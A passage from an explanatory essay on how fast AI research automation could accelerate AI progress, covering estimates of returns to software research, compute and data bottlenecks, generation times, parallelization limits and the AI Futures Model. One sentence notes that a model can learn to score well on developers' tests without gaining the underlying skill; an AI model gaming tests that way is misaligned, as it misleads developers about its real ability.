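| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, tools and prompting bring further gains | 4 |
| Computation for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't exploit ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
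| Returns get worse before full automation, assumed for 2030 | 1.2 |

They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around the final figure and think there is about a 60 percent chance that progress accelerates at first.

The final 1.2 depends heavily on the second row. Davidson and Houlden assume that training a model with twice the effective compute is worth as much as doubling the number of copies twice. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. If the more capable model were worth only one doubling and the other adjustments stayed in proportion, r would finish at about 0.6 and progress would slow from the start.

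Davidson and Houlden estimate the limits by comparing AI training with human learning. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime, and suppose the first AI to automate all AI research will take 10²⁸ to train. That leaves room for about four orders of magnitude of improvement before AI learns as efficiently as a person, or between two and six given the uncertainty.

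Davidson and Houlden then estimate how far human learning is from the best possible. People don't live long enough to take in as much data as a brain that size could probably use, and experts spend much of their lives on things unrelated to their work. Signals between brain cells are also slow. Multiplying their guesses for factors like these gives another 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, which they cut to 4 to 10 in case they had counted some gains twice. In total, software could therefore improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation.

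This is one of the most speculative parts of the forecast. The largest measured improvement cited is a factor of 100 over three years, for training a model as good as GPT-2. Eth and Davidson give a more general reason to expect plenty of room for improvement. Humans were the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science, but that is no reason to think they are close to the most intelligent possible.

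Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software quality and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, the middle of their range, progress would then accelerate for almost two orders of magnitude before slowing. If r starts at 3.6, progress would accelerate for more than two thirds of the way.

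### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden combined these ranges with their estimate of the initial speed-up, again by running the model many times. They measured the result in years of overall AI progress at the recent rate, a rate that includes progress from more computation.

| Amount of progress | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
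| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Three years is about the time from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, or from that ChatGPT to OpenAI's o3. Davidson and Houlden think progress at this rate, starting from AI as good as top human researchers, would make AI significantly superhuman in many broad fields. They don't expect 30 years of progress in one year without a major change in how people build AI.

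Feedback from better AI to better research contributes less to these results than the word "explosion" suggests. At their median values, which allow for duplicated work and fixed computation, each doubling of software quality at first takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before. In Chan and colleagues' example, it takes 24 percent less.

Most of the rapid progress in Davidson and Houlden's model comes from the initial speed-up. They assume that software accounts for half of recent AI progress, so fitting three years of overall progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast as it has recently. Their range of 2 to 32 for the initial speed-up gives a 60 percent chance of at least six. Fitting ten years into one requires a factor of 20, which has a 17 percent chance. The full model gives almost exactly the same chances of three and ten years of progress in one year,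 so the runs in which progress accelerates roughly balance those in which it slows down. The evidence for the initial speed-up therefore matters at least as much to their forecast as the evidence for r.

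## Whether computation for experiments would hold the loop back

Both the initial speed-up and r depend on how much an automated workforce could achieve with the chips a company already has. Researchers need chips as well as ideas, because they usually can't tell whether a new training method works until they train models with it. Even then, a method that works in a small model may not work in a larger one. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many changes that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

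Other ideas help little until models are large enough. Epoch AI's newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the examples of training a model on human feedback and training it to reason at length. Both would plausibly have been a waste of time with GPT-2.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists inputs that could run short as AI improves: computation for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers, as well as data and human labour. A shortage of one input matters less if more of another can make up for it.

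### How far labour can replace computation

Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity production function:

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

F is the effective amount of research, K is the computation available for experiments, L is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on computation. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how readily labour can make up for a shortage of computation. In Tadepalli's model, σ described a trade-off between different research tasks, so his value of 0.61 doesn't apply here.

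If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for the missing computation. If σ is below 1, research has a ceiling, however much labour is added. At exactly 1, the function becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ), which has no ceiling, but each extra researcher adds less than the one before.

The following example gives computation and labour equal weight, keeps computation fixed, and leaves out duplicated work. The figures show how many times faster research becomes as labour increases.

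| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 | 3,200 | No limit |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

At a σ of 0.1, a hundredfold increase in researchers speeds up research by 8 percent, and further increases do nothing. But a σ slightly below 1 still allows a large speed-up. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* puts the maximum speed-up at about 30 times for a ρ of −0.2, which corresponds to the table's row for a σ of 0.83. Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up would need a σ of at least about 0.77 in this example.

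Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this function into the growth equation in place of research labour. They then worked out when progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips:

- If σ is above 1, r must be above 1, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, r × (1 − γ) must be above 1. This is why Ho and Whitfill, with γ at about two thirds, divided r by three.
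- If σ is below 1, new ideas must get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

### What four companies' spending shows

When chips get cheaper relative to salaries, a company that can easily replace researchers with computation will buy much more computation, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions will keep the same ratio. Whitfill and Wu used this difference to estimate σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other, from 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

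The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, a company uses about six times as much computation per employee when the price of computation halves relative to wages. Labour and computation would then be strong substitutes, and a fixed supply of chips would not prevent an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. Chips got cheaper over the decade, but the largest runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computation, as they would if labour couldn't replace experiments. This version gives a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which extra researchers achieve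 nothing without extra experiments.

The data aren't enough to tell which version is right. The baseline uses better data, but its σ fell from 2.58 to about zero when the size of training runs was taken into account, which shouldn't have happened if the baseline were correct. The other version has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu's only source on research computation was a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They assumed the same ratio for every company and year, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

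The other figures are rough too. The employee counts include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The data also cover only four companies, all growing rapidly, which makes it hard to separate the effect of cheaper chips from that of other changes.

### Whether experiments have to keep growing

The two versions differ in how they treat the effect of better software on experiments. Suppose a company doubles the efficiency of its training methods. It can repeat last year's experiments with half the computation, so the same chips can run twice as many. If those experiments are still useful, K effectively doubles along with the number of AI researchers. F then doubles too, whatever the value of σ, and progress accelerates whenever r is above 1.

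But the company can also use the better methods to train a more advanced model on its largest cluster. If researchers need to test ideas at close to that model's scale, each experiment becomes more demanding by the same factor. The company can then run no more experiments than before, and a low σ limits progress. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computation mixed because nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in this way.

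Eth and Davidson, in their article for Forethought, give several reasons to think that limited computation for experiments might not hold the loop back. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, so AI researchers might learn enough from small runs to skip many large ones. They could also concentrate on prompting, fine-tuning and tools, which need less computation, or even develop a kind of AI that needs no training. Eth and Davidson accept that such workarounds could slow progress substantially.

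The GPT-4 example shows that researchers can predict how a chosen method will perform in a larger model. Choosing between new methods is harder, as Paino's experience suggests. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed ability to extrapolate doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, because it multiplies the number of useful experiments only once. To change them, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. If labour were already plentiful, learning the same amount from runs a tenth of the size could make progress up to ten times as fast.

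Aschenbrenner also expects automated researchers to get more from each experiment by testing ideas in small runs and avoiding bugs that waste computation. Kokotajlo and Lifland make a similar argument and also cite better research taste. In the production function, better taste acts like extra computation, so it can raise the limit on progress that remains however many copies of the AI researchers are added.

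Their guess that researchers with a tenth of the computation would work at 40 percent of their present speed doesn't determine σ, even if it is accurate. The guess fits a σ of 1 with a weight of 0.4 on computation. In that case, making everyone think 30 times as fast would make research nearly 8 times as fast, and more labour would always bring further gains. The guess fits a σ of 0.5 with a weight of one sixth equally well. The same change would then make research about 5 times as fast, and no amount of labour could make it more than 6 times as fast.

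### Gains that grow with scale

Some of the people who doubt these replies work or have worked at Epoch AI. In the podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who forecast AI progress there before founding the startup Mechanize, argue that an intelligence explosion is implausible. The Epoch AI newsletter post also predicts strong limits from computation, based partly on new evidence about past software progress.

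In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models using the transformer and an older design, the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. By contrast, the choice between two common procedures for adjusting a model during training seemed to make the same proportional difference at every scale.

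If these curves continue to 10²³ operations, training has become more than 20,000 times as efficient since the LSTM. Most of the gain comes from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. This supports Chan and colleagues' concern that estimates of r count gains from larger training runs as the result of research.

The largest experiments used only about 10¹⁸ operations, so the figure of 20,000 assumes that the trend continues for another five orders of magnitude, which it might not. Gundlach and colleagues also used an estimate from other research for the gains from better data, and they left out improvements made after a model's initial training.

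Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that researchers often need large models to discover such ideas. On a model with 165 million parameters, he and his colleagues tested three improvements that work at any scale. Together these made training 3.5 times as efficient, compared with published estimates of 10 to 50 times for the transformer at large scale. Josephson suggests that ideas that need scale have accounted for perhaps 99 percent of the total gain.

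One of his examples is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 but tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so its value only became clear later. Davidson has replied that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though there are fewer experiments at frontier scale. Josephson answers that leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which may be enough to identify ideas that work at scale.

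The transformer fits Josephson's argument less well. Gundlach and colleagues found that it was already 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations, roughly a ten-billionth of what GPT-4 took to train. A researcher with very little hardware could have seen that advantage and that it was growing. The results are therefore better evidence that past estimates of r are too high than that AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips couldn't find an advance as large as the transformer. If AI researchers did find one, the company could use it at full scale immediately.

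The Epoch AI author accepts this possibility but thinks such ideas are probably hard to find, since people would otherwise have found more of them already. The author also estimates that software improves about tenfold a year, rather than the threefold used in many estimates of r, which makes an explosion more likely. Overall, the author came to think an explosion was less likely than before, but still gave about a 15 percent chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year, which is roughly Aschenbrenner's decade of algorithmic progress.

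### Data as a second scarce input

Better algorithms may not explain most of that tenfold rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress each year would have made training about a million times as efficient. Their designs seem too similar to explain such a large gain, and the newsletter's author thinks most of it came from better training data.

Some of that data comes from other models. For example, developers trained DistilBERT to imitate a larger model, BERT. It kept 97 percent of BERT's abilities with about 3 percent of the training computation. This method, called distillation, reproduces existing abilities with much less computation. But it needs a better model to imitate, so it can't by itself produce abilities that no model has yet.

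If progress depends mainly on data, a fixed stock of chips may be less of a problem, because AI researchers could improve the data instead. But useful data could then run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to demonstrate tasks to an AI that is better at them than they are.

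In mathematics and coding, developers have found a way around both problems. A model attempts a task, a program checks the answer or runs the code, and the model learns from whether it succeeded. The model can keep practising as long as there are suitable tasks and enough chips. Models can practise much of AI research in a similar way, since an AI agent can change a training program and measure whether the resulting model learns faster.

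Answers come more slowly in other fields. An AI can propose thousands of drugs in a day, but finding out which ones help patients takes slow, expensive trials with noisy results. More synthetic data can't replace those trials if nobody knows which of the invented examples are true. Even in software, a model can learn to do well on the tests developers use without becoming equally good at the work those tests represent.

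A software loop could therefore make AI much better at AI research without producing superintelligence, which has to excel in these slower fields too. That would delay the end of takeoff even if the loop never ran short of computation. AI might avoid this delay by learning more from the same data. Cunningham and colleagues cite researchers who argue that most algorithmic progress already comes from such gains. If so, a shortage of data needn't stop progress.

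### An experiment inside a company

Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning computation budgets to researchers and measuring how much software progress each group makes. They also suggest testing how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones, and using controlled experiments to measure how much progress comes from data.

An AI company could estimate σ more accurately by randomly varying the amount of AI labour as well. Some teams would get ten times as many AI researchers, some ten times as much computation, some both and some neither. If labour and computation are weighted equally, ten times the labour on the same chips would make a team about 4.6 times as productive if σ is 2.58, but only 8 percent more productive if σ is 0.1. The company would have to test the teams' best methods in a large training run to avoid counting ideas that work only in small models.

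To decide between Whitfill and Wu's two versions, the company could repeat the trial after its largest training runs had grown, giving the teams the same chips as before. If extra AI labour helped much less than it did the first time, that would suggest experiments have to grow with the largest training runs.

Such a trial would be expensive, and few organisations could run it, because the final tests need frontier-scale computation. It could also miss the rare ideas that matter most, since a few dozen teams working for several months might produce many small improvements but nothing as important as the transformer. Teams would have to keep their discoveries from one another during the trial. A clear result for ten times the labour also wouldn't show what would happen with ten thousand times as much.

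Companies could supply some of the missing evidence without a trial. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide research spending between staff, computation for experiments and computation for running AI researchers. Economists could then use those figures to at least replace the fixed one-third ratio that makes Whitfill and Wu's second estimate unreliable.

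## Training time, sequential work and tasks that resist automation

Even a company with plenty of automated researchers and enough chips for their experiments would face delays. New models take time to train, some research has to happen in a fixed order, and people may still have to do part of the work. The growth equation behind most estimates of a software explosion leaves out these delays.

In the example from Chan and colleagues, progress takes 17 months to speed up tenfold because each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before. If the equation held forever, software quality would double infinitely many times by about month 19, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

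Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects AI progress to actually reach infinity. Forecasters use curves that do because they may describe part of an intelligence explosion well, much as exponential growth can describe a population until it gets overcrowded. Ord also shows that these curves reach infinity only because the equation behind them treats AI progress as continuous.

### Why a singularity needs ever shorter generations

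An AI system can't help with research until somebody has built it, so a feedback loop in AI research moves in steps. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, short enough for a smooth curve to describe well. In AI research, each step is one generation of AI systems and can take months.

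The table follows two imaginary companies whose first generation takes three months. Every generation at the fixed company takes three months, but the gains grow. The first generation doubles the effective compute of the company's newest model, the next multiplies it by four, and the next by eight. At the shrinking company, each generation only doubles effective compute but takes half as long as the last.

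| Generation | Fixed: finished after | Fixed: effective compute | Shrinking: finished after | Shrinking: effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 2 times | 3 months | 2 times |
| 2 | 6 months | 8 times | 4.5 months | 4 times |
| 3 | 9 months | 64 times | 5.25 months | 8 times |
| 4 | 12 months | 1,024 times | 5.6 months | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 months | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ times | 5.99 months | 1,024 times |
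| All later ones | Never | Always finite | 6 months | No limit |

The fixed company grows faster than exponentially, since an exponential would multiply by the same factor each time. It still never reaches a singularity, because it can complete only a finite number of generations before any given date. The shrinking company completes infinitely many within six months. Ord proves that a singularity in a stepwise process requires two things:

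- The generation times must add up to a finite total.
- The gains must add up to an infinite total.

A large gain per generation can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. If they were 3 months, then 3/2, 3/3, 3/4 and so on, they would approach zero, but their total would grow without limit, so there would be no singularity. The company whose generation times shrink fast enough would reach its singularity even if each generation added only the same fixed amount.

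On this schedule, though, the twentieth generation would take about 15 seconds, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops do take seconds, such as an AI redesigning the program that gives it tools and instructions, but he expects the gains from that to run out quickly if the model inside the program stays the same. Improving a model's main training takes months, and designing a successor to the most advanced method of printing chips could take decades.

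Ord therefore considers it plausible that an explosion would have several phases. Growth would accelerate while AI shortened the generations, continue as a very fast exponential once generations could get no shorter, and level off as the technology approached its limits.

A minimum generation time can rule out a singularity and still allow a fast takeoff. Suppose the company with shrinking generation times can't get them below two weeks. It would finish 17 generations in the first year, and effective compute would rise about 130,000-fold if each generation still doubled it. That is five orders of magnitude, or roughly the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Ord makes a similar point with a constant tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of human-only progress into each year. He thinks even this could be dangerously fast.

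Ord's argument also implies that an explosion is harder to recognise in advance. Monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20, then 30 would never produce a singularity if the pattern continued, though it looks like the beginning of one. Whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole future course of growth, so no measurement over a limited period can settle it. An r above 1 is therefore only limited evidence that progress will keep accelerating.

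In Lifland and Jurkovic's superexponential case, the time horizon becomes infinite. Ord points out that this would mean only that an AI could do METR's kind of task, of any length, with perfect reliability. The AI might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

### Training the next model

The most important delay in software research is probably training a leading model, which takes three months or more. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much such delays would limit progress.

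A company can avoid part of the delay by training an existing model further on particular skills or giving it better tools, then putting it back to work within days or weeks. AI 2027 relies on this when OpenBrain begins updating Agent-2 every day. But it may not be possible to add every improvement to a finished model. A better basic design, for example, may require training a new model from the beginning.

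More efficient algorithms can shorten that training. If efficiency doubles, the company can either train a model as good as the last one in six weeks instead of three months, or keep training for three months and get a model with twice the effective compute. To halve the training time and also double the effective compute, as the shrinking company does, researchers have to make training four times as efficient in every generation.

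Eth and Davidson considered this route in their work for Forethought. In their example, as Ord describes it, each AI system makes small changes to its design and training process so that its successor trains and runs slightly faster. If this could go on for ever, training times would keep falling and the loop could reach a singularity. Eth and Davidson don't suggest that it could, and Ord expects training time to reach a minimum. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either workaround can go.

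Research would continue during training even if every run took three months. Suppose automated researchers improve software at ten times the 2026 pace, so that efficiency doubles about every two weeks. During one training run they would double efficiency almost seven times, giving the next model about a hundredfold improvement. The company would go without the extra speed of a better AI researcher for those three months, but it would keep its tenfold pace. Most of the rapid progress in Davidson and Houlden's forecast comes from the initial speed-up, which doesn't depend on frequent retraining.

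How much retraining lengthens a takeoff depends on how many new models the company has to train one after another. If each full training run takes three months, the company can complete four in a year. If superintelligence is two models away, retraining may add a few months. If it is eight models away and each needs a full run, takeoff lasts at least two years, however clever the researchers are. In AI 2027, only about two months separate Agent-4 from Agent-5, which is less than one such run. This is possible in the story because Agent-4 rewrites much of its own network.

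Outsiders can't easily tell how long these cycles take inside a company. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, both for a model's main training and for its later training on problems with checkable answers.

### How many researchers can work at once

Shorter training would help less if a company couldn't use all its researchers. In the growth equation, duplicated work reduces the benefit of adding researchers but never eliminates it. With Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6, a hundred times as many researchers make progress 16 times as fast, and a million times as many make it 4,000 times as fast.

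Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that adding researchers can't speed up progress without limit. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory produce robots more cheaply. However many engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find a possible improvement, build it and test it, probably several times over, and each round depends on the one before.

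AI research also involves work that must be done in sequence. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so more chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't make any one of them finish sooner. The company also can't avoid sequential work by testing every possible model at once, because a model with ten trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) has more possible versions than anyone could ever store.

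AI researchers also have to coordinate. A million of them are useful only if they can find a million different things worth doing, learn from one another's results and combine them. Trammell expects AIs to be much better at this than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records immediately. He thinks replacing human researchers with AIs could therefore bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together. After that, the limit would rise only as researchers developed better ways to coordinate, such as Anthropic's software for running teams of agents.

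Trammell calls these methods and tools parallelization technology. In his model, research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means to use them together. Suppose r is above 1, so that the standard equation predicts an explosion. Trammell's model then allows three outcomes:

- If the limit on useful researchers rises at least as fast as their number, the explosion happens as the standard equation predicts.
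- If the limit rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technology itself improves, progress still accelerates, but more slowly.
- If the limit rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

Even the last outcome could include a fast takeoff if the one-time increase were large enough. If a company could use a hundred times as many researchers as before, but no more than that, it would still make progress 16 times as fast at a λ of 0.6. Trammell thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. But he argues that nobody can infer its timing, or even be sure it will happen, from past estimates of r alone, because in the past a shortage of researchers usually mattered more than the difficulty of using them together.

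*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that the insights behind new designs and training methods come one after another, so adding more AI agents doesn't help to produce them. This seems too strong, because many agents can explore different ideas and the company can keep the best one. Even if it were true, it would remove only part of the expected speed-up, because an AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person could still fit a year of sequential thinking into a few days. In Davidson and Houlden's simple economic model, faster thinking alone makes progress about 5.5 times as fast.

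AIs that are better at research could also speed up progress without any increase in their number. Trammell mentions that they could develop better research taste, and that developers could make them think less alike, since their biases are currently very similar. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Researchers have barely studied how quickly the limit on parallel work could rise. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Beyond some group size, additional agents would mostly repeat one another's work. Researchers could then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how much that size changes.

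### Work that people still have to do

Trammell's model and the growth equation both assume that AI can do all of the research. Suppose instead that people still have to do one week's work in a ten-week project. Amdahl's law then caps the gain at tenfold, however fast AI does the other nine weeks' worth. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the law's general formula to scientific progress:

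speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Here f is the fraction of the work that AI speeds up, and S is how many times faster that part becomes.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI part 10 times as fast | AI part 100 times as fast | AI part takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 9.9 times | 91 times | 1,000 times |

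Once AI does 90 percent of the work a hundred times as fast, making it even faster saves almost no time, and automating more of the work helps much more. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* quotes the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, who argue that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The article's example is research that consists of summarising papers and moving liquids between test tubes. However quickly AI summarises the papers, somebody still has to do the laboratory work before another paper can be written.

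The tenfold cap applies only if the remaining tenth of the work neither speeds up nor shrinks. Each time AI takes over half of what is left, the cap doubles. If that happened every three months, the cap would rise from 10 to 160 within a year. Forecasters therefore need to estimate both how much of the work AI can do today and how quickly it will take over the rest.

The formula also assumes that every project needs its parts in fixed proportions. In practice, researchers who are short of one kind of work can often do more of another. For example, they might run many cheap automated tests and ask an expert to look only at the most promising results. Tadepalli includes this possibility in his model of research tasks. With unlimited AI labour, the most research a company could do, compared with people working alone, is:

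(1 / share of tasks only people can do)^(1 / (1 − σ))

If σ is 0, one kind of work can't make up for another, and automating 90 percent of the tasks gives the same tenfold cap. With Tadepalli's estimate of 0.61, the cap is about 370-fold, and halving the share of tasks left to humans raises it sixfold. A company would need an enormous amount of AI labour to get close to the 370-fold cap. With a thousand times as much AI labour as human labour, his model gives about 200 times as much research. Progress would speed up by less, because some of that research would duplicate other work or have to wait for computation.

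The gap between 10 and 370 comes entirely from σ, so the severity of the bottlenecks matters a great deal. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones names three things that determine how much AI will speed up a field: the share of tasks AI does, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are.

### When automation advances fast enough

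Tadepalli's model covers only software research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) consider a whole economy, in which progress in one field helps research in others through what they call an innovation network. For instance, better AI software can help engineers design chips, and better chips let software researchers run more AIs.

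The model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, research and automation in one sector make researchers in other sectors more productive. In the economic loop, new technology raises output, and the extra money pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the tendency for ideas to get harder to find. Software might therefore need help from hardware and a growing economy to sustain an explosion.

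In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years. They also find that the result holds even when some tasks are hard to automate, as long as automation advances fast enough.

Six years is when quantities in the model become infinite, not an estimate of how long takeoff would last. AI could surpass people at every cognitive task well before then. Ord's objection also applies, because the model's equations are continuous and have no minimum generation time. The simulation is better evidence that a small amount of automation outside software could strengthen the loop than that any particular event will happen in the sixth year. The economic loop is less relevant to a takeoff of a year or less, since companies need time to earn more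 money and turn it into chips and data centres.

Chan and colleagues take the result as indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion. They add that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay difficult for AI or how much those tasks would slow the rest. Under the strict formula, if people permanently had to do a twentieth of the work, progress could be at most 20 times as fast, and a decade of progress could still take as little as six months. If they had to do a fifth of it, the same decade of progress would take at least two years.

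## Which assumptions make early arrival and fast takeoff go together

Diminishing returns, scarce computation and work that only people can do affect both when takeoff begins and how long it lasts. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, uses one set of equations to project a leading AI company's progress from the present to superintelligence, so a forecaster can change one assumption and see whether it affects the start of takeoff, its length, or both.

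### From coding to superintelligence in one loop

The model tracks progress in effective compute, E = C × S, where C is the computation for training and S is the efficiency of the software. The company increases C by buying chips and S by doing research:

S′ = S^(1 − β) × T × X

As in Kwa's model, S′ is the speed of software progress and β reflects diminishing returns. X is how fast the company runs experiments, which depends on coding labour and chips. T is research taste, measured by how much more the company gains from each experiment.

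AI takes over coding first. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of the coding tasks, so the company runs experiments faster and its software improves faster, which makes effective compute rise faster still. This continues until the automated coder arrives. The December version used METR's time horizons to determine how much effective compute the automated coder requires.

Coding labour alone can't keep research accelerating, because the company runs short of chips for experiments. In the model, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between coding labour and computation is about 0.87, and any value below 1 limits how much extra coding labour can speed up research. The team was very unsure of that limit and gave a 90 percent range of 2 to 201 times for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour.

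After that, progress depends mainly on taste. The model sets the median human researcher's taste at 1 and that of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile at 3.7, meaning the top researcher's experiments are 3.7 times as valuable. As effective compute grows, an AI moves up this scale. At first its judgement is better than only the weakest researchers', which helps little. Once it matches the best researcher, the company has a superhuman AI researcher and no longer needs human researchers. Unlike the 2025 definition of a superhuman AI researcher, this definition doesn't also require the AI to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous.

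In the last stage, taste improves beyond the human range. This stage's milestones include TED-AI (top-human-expert-dominating AI), which is at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence. The team converts research ability into general ability only very roughly, so the dates for these two milestones are less reliable than the date for the superhuman AI researcher.

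### How long the model's takeoffs last

With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26 percent chance of getting from the automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43 percent chance in under three years. The median was about five years. In the fastest runs, AI went from matching the best researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration in AI progress did not last, and the company had to wait for more chips.

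In the model, the step from superhuman coder to superintelligence also had a 38 percent chance of taking no longer than the median in AI 2027's takeoff forecast, about a year. This is higher than 26 percent because a superhuman coder has to be faster and cheaper to run than an automated coder, so it is already closer to superintelligence.

The fastest takeoffs usually depend on what the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity. Suppose a company has fully automated its research, gets no more chips, and gains nothing more from better coding. Better software still gives its AIs better taste, which in turn improves the software. If taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, software grows at a rate proportional to S^(m − β). Each doubling of taste then takes this many times as long as the one before:

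2^(β/m − 1)

The doublings get shorter if m is greater than β, so m/β plays the same role as r. Lifland's median values were 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, which make each doubling take 20 percent longer than the last, so taste alone doesn't sustain the acceleration in his median case. The doublings got shorter in 38 percent of runs (the match with the earlier 38 percent is a coincidence). In 17 percent of runs, they shortened at least as steeply as in AI 2027, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the last.

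At an m of 0.248, effective compute has to double four times for taste to double once. Going from the best human to a superintelligent AI researcher takes two further 3.7-fold jumps in taste, which would require about 15 doublings of effective compute. That is 4.6 orders of magnitude, or roughly the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Some of this can come from more chips, because the company's stock of them grows during takeoff in the model. That growth makes very slow takeoffs less likely than in the 2025 forecast.

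Small disagreements about taste can move a forecaster across the threshold. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists the values that Lifland, Halstead and Kokotajlo used for how quickly AI taste improves (the slope) and for how much better the best researcher is than the median one. The last column below shows what the formula gives with those values and Lifland's December values for everything else. Only the first row's result has been published.

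| Forecaster | Slope | Best researcher relative to median | Each doubling of taste, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 11% shorter |

There is little evidence for these settings. The team first estimated the slope from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other kinds of task. Lifland raised his figure in August because of a test of research taste that P-Zero Research had not yet published. A survey of 12 people gave some support for the shape of the taste scale among human researchers. But nobody has data on whether the scale continues in the same way above the best human, the range in which the fast takeoffs happen.

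### What ties the two together

Early arrival and fast takeoff go together in the model. Among the runs in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35 percent have taste feedback stronger than AI 2027's, which is still a minority but about twice the share among all runs.

Early arrival and fast takeoff go together partly because some parameters make automation more powerful both before and after the superhuman coder. The forecasters also assumed that runs with fast improvement in coding ability would tend to have fast improvement in research taste, so part of the link was built into the model rather than discovered by running it.

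A forecaster who expects both early arrival and fast takeoff is relying on five assumptions:

- Larger versions of present AI systems can automate research without a new paradigm, meaning a basically different way of building AI.
- AI that does only part of the research already shortens the wait for AI that does all of it.
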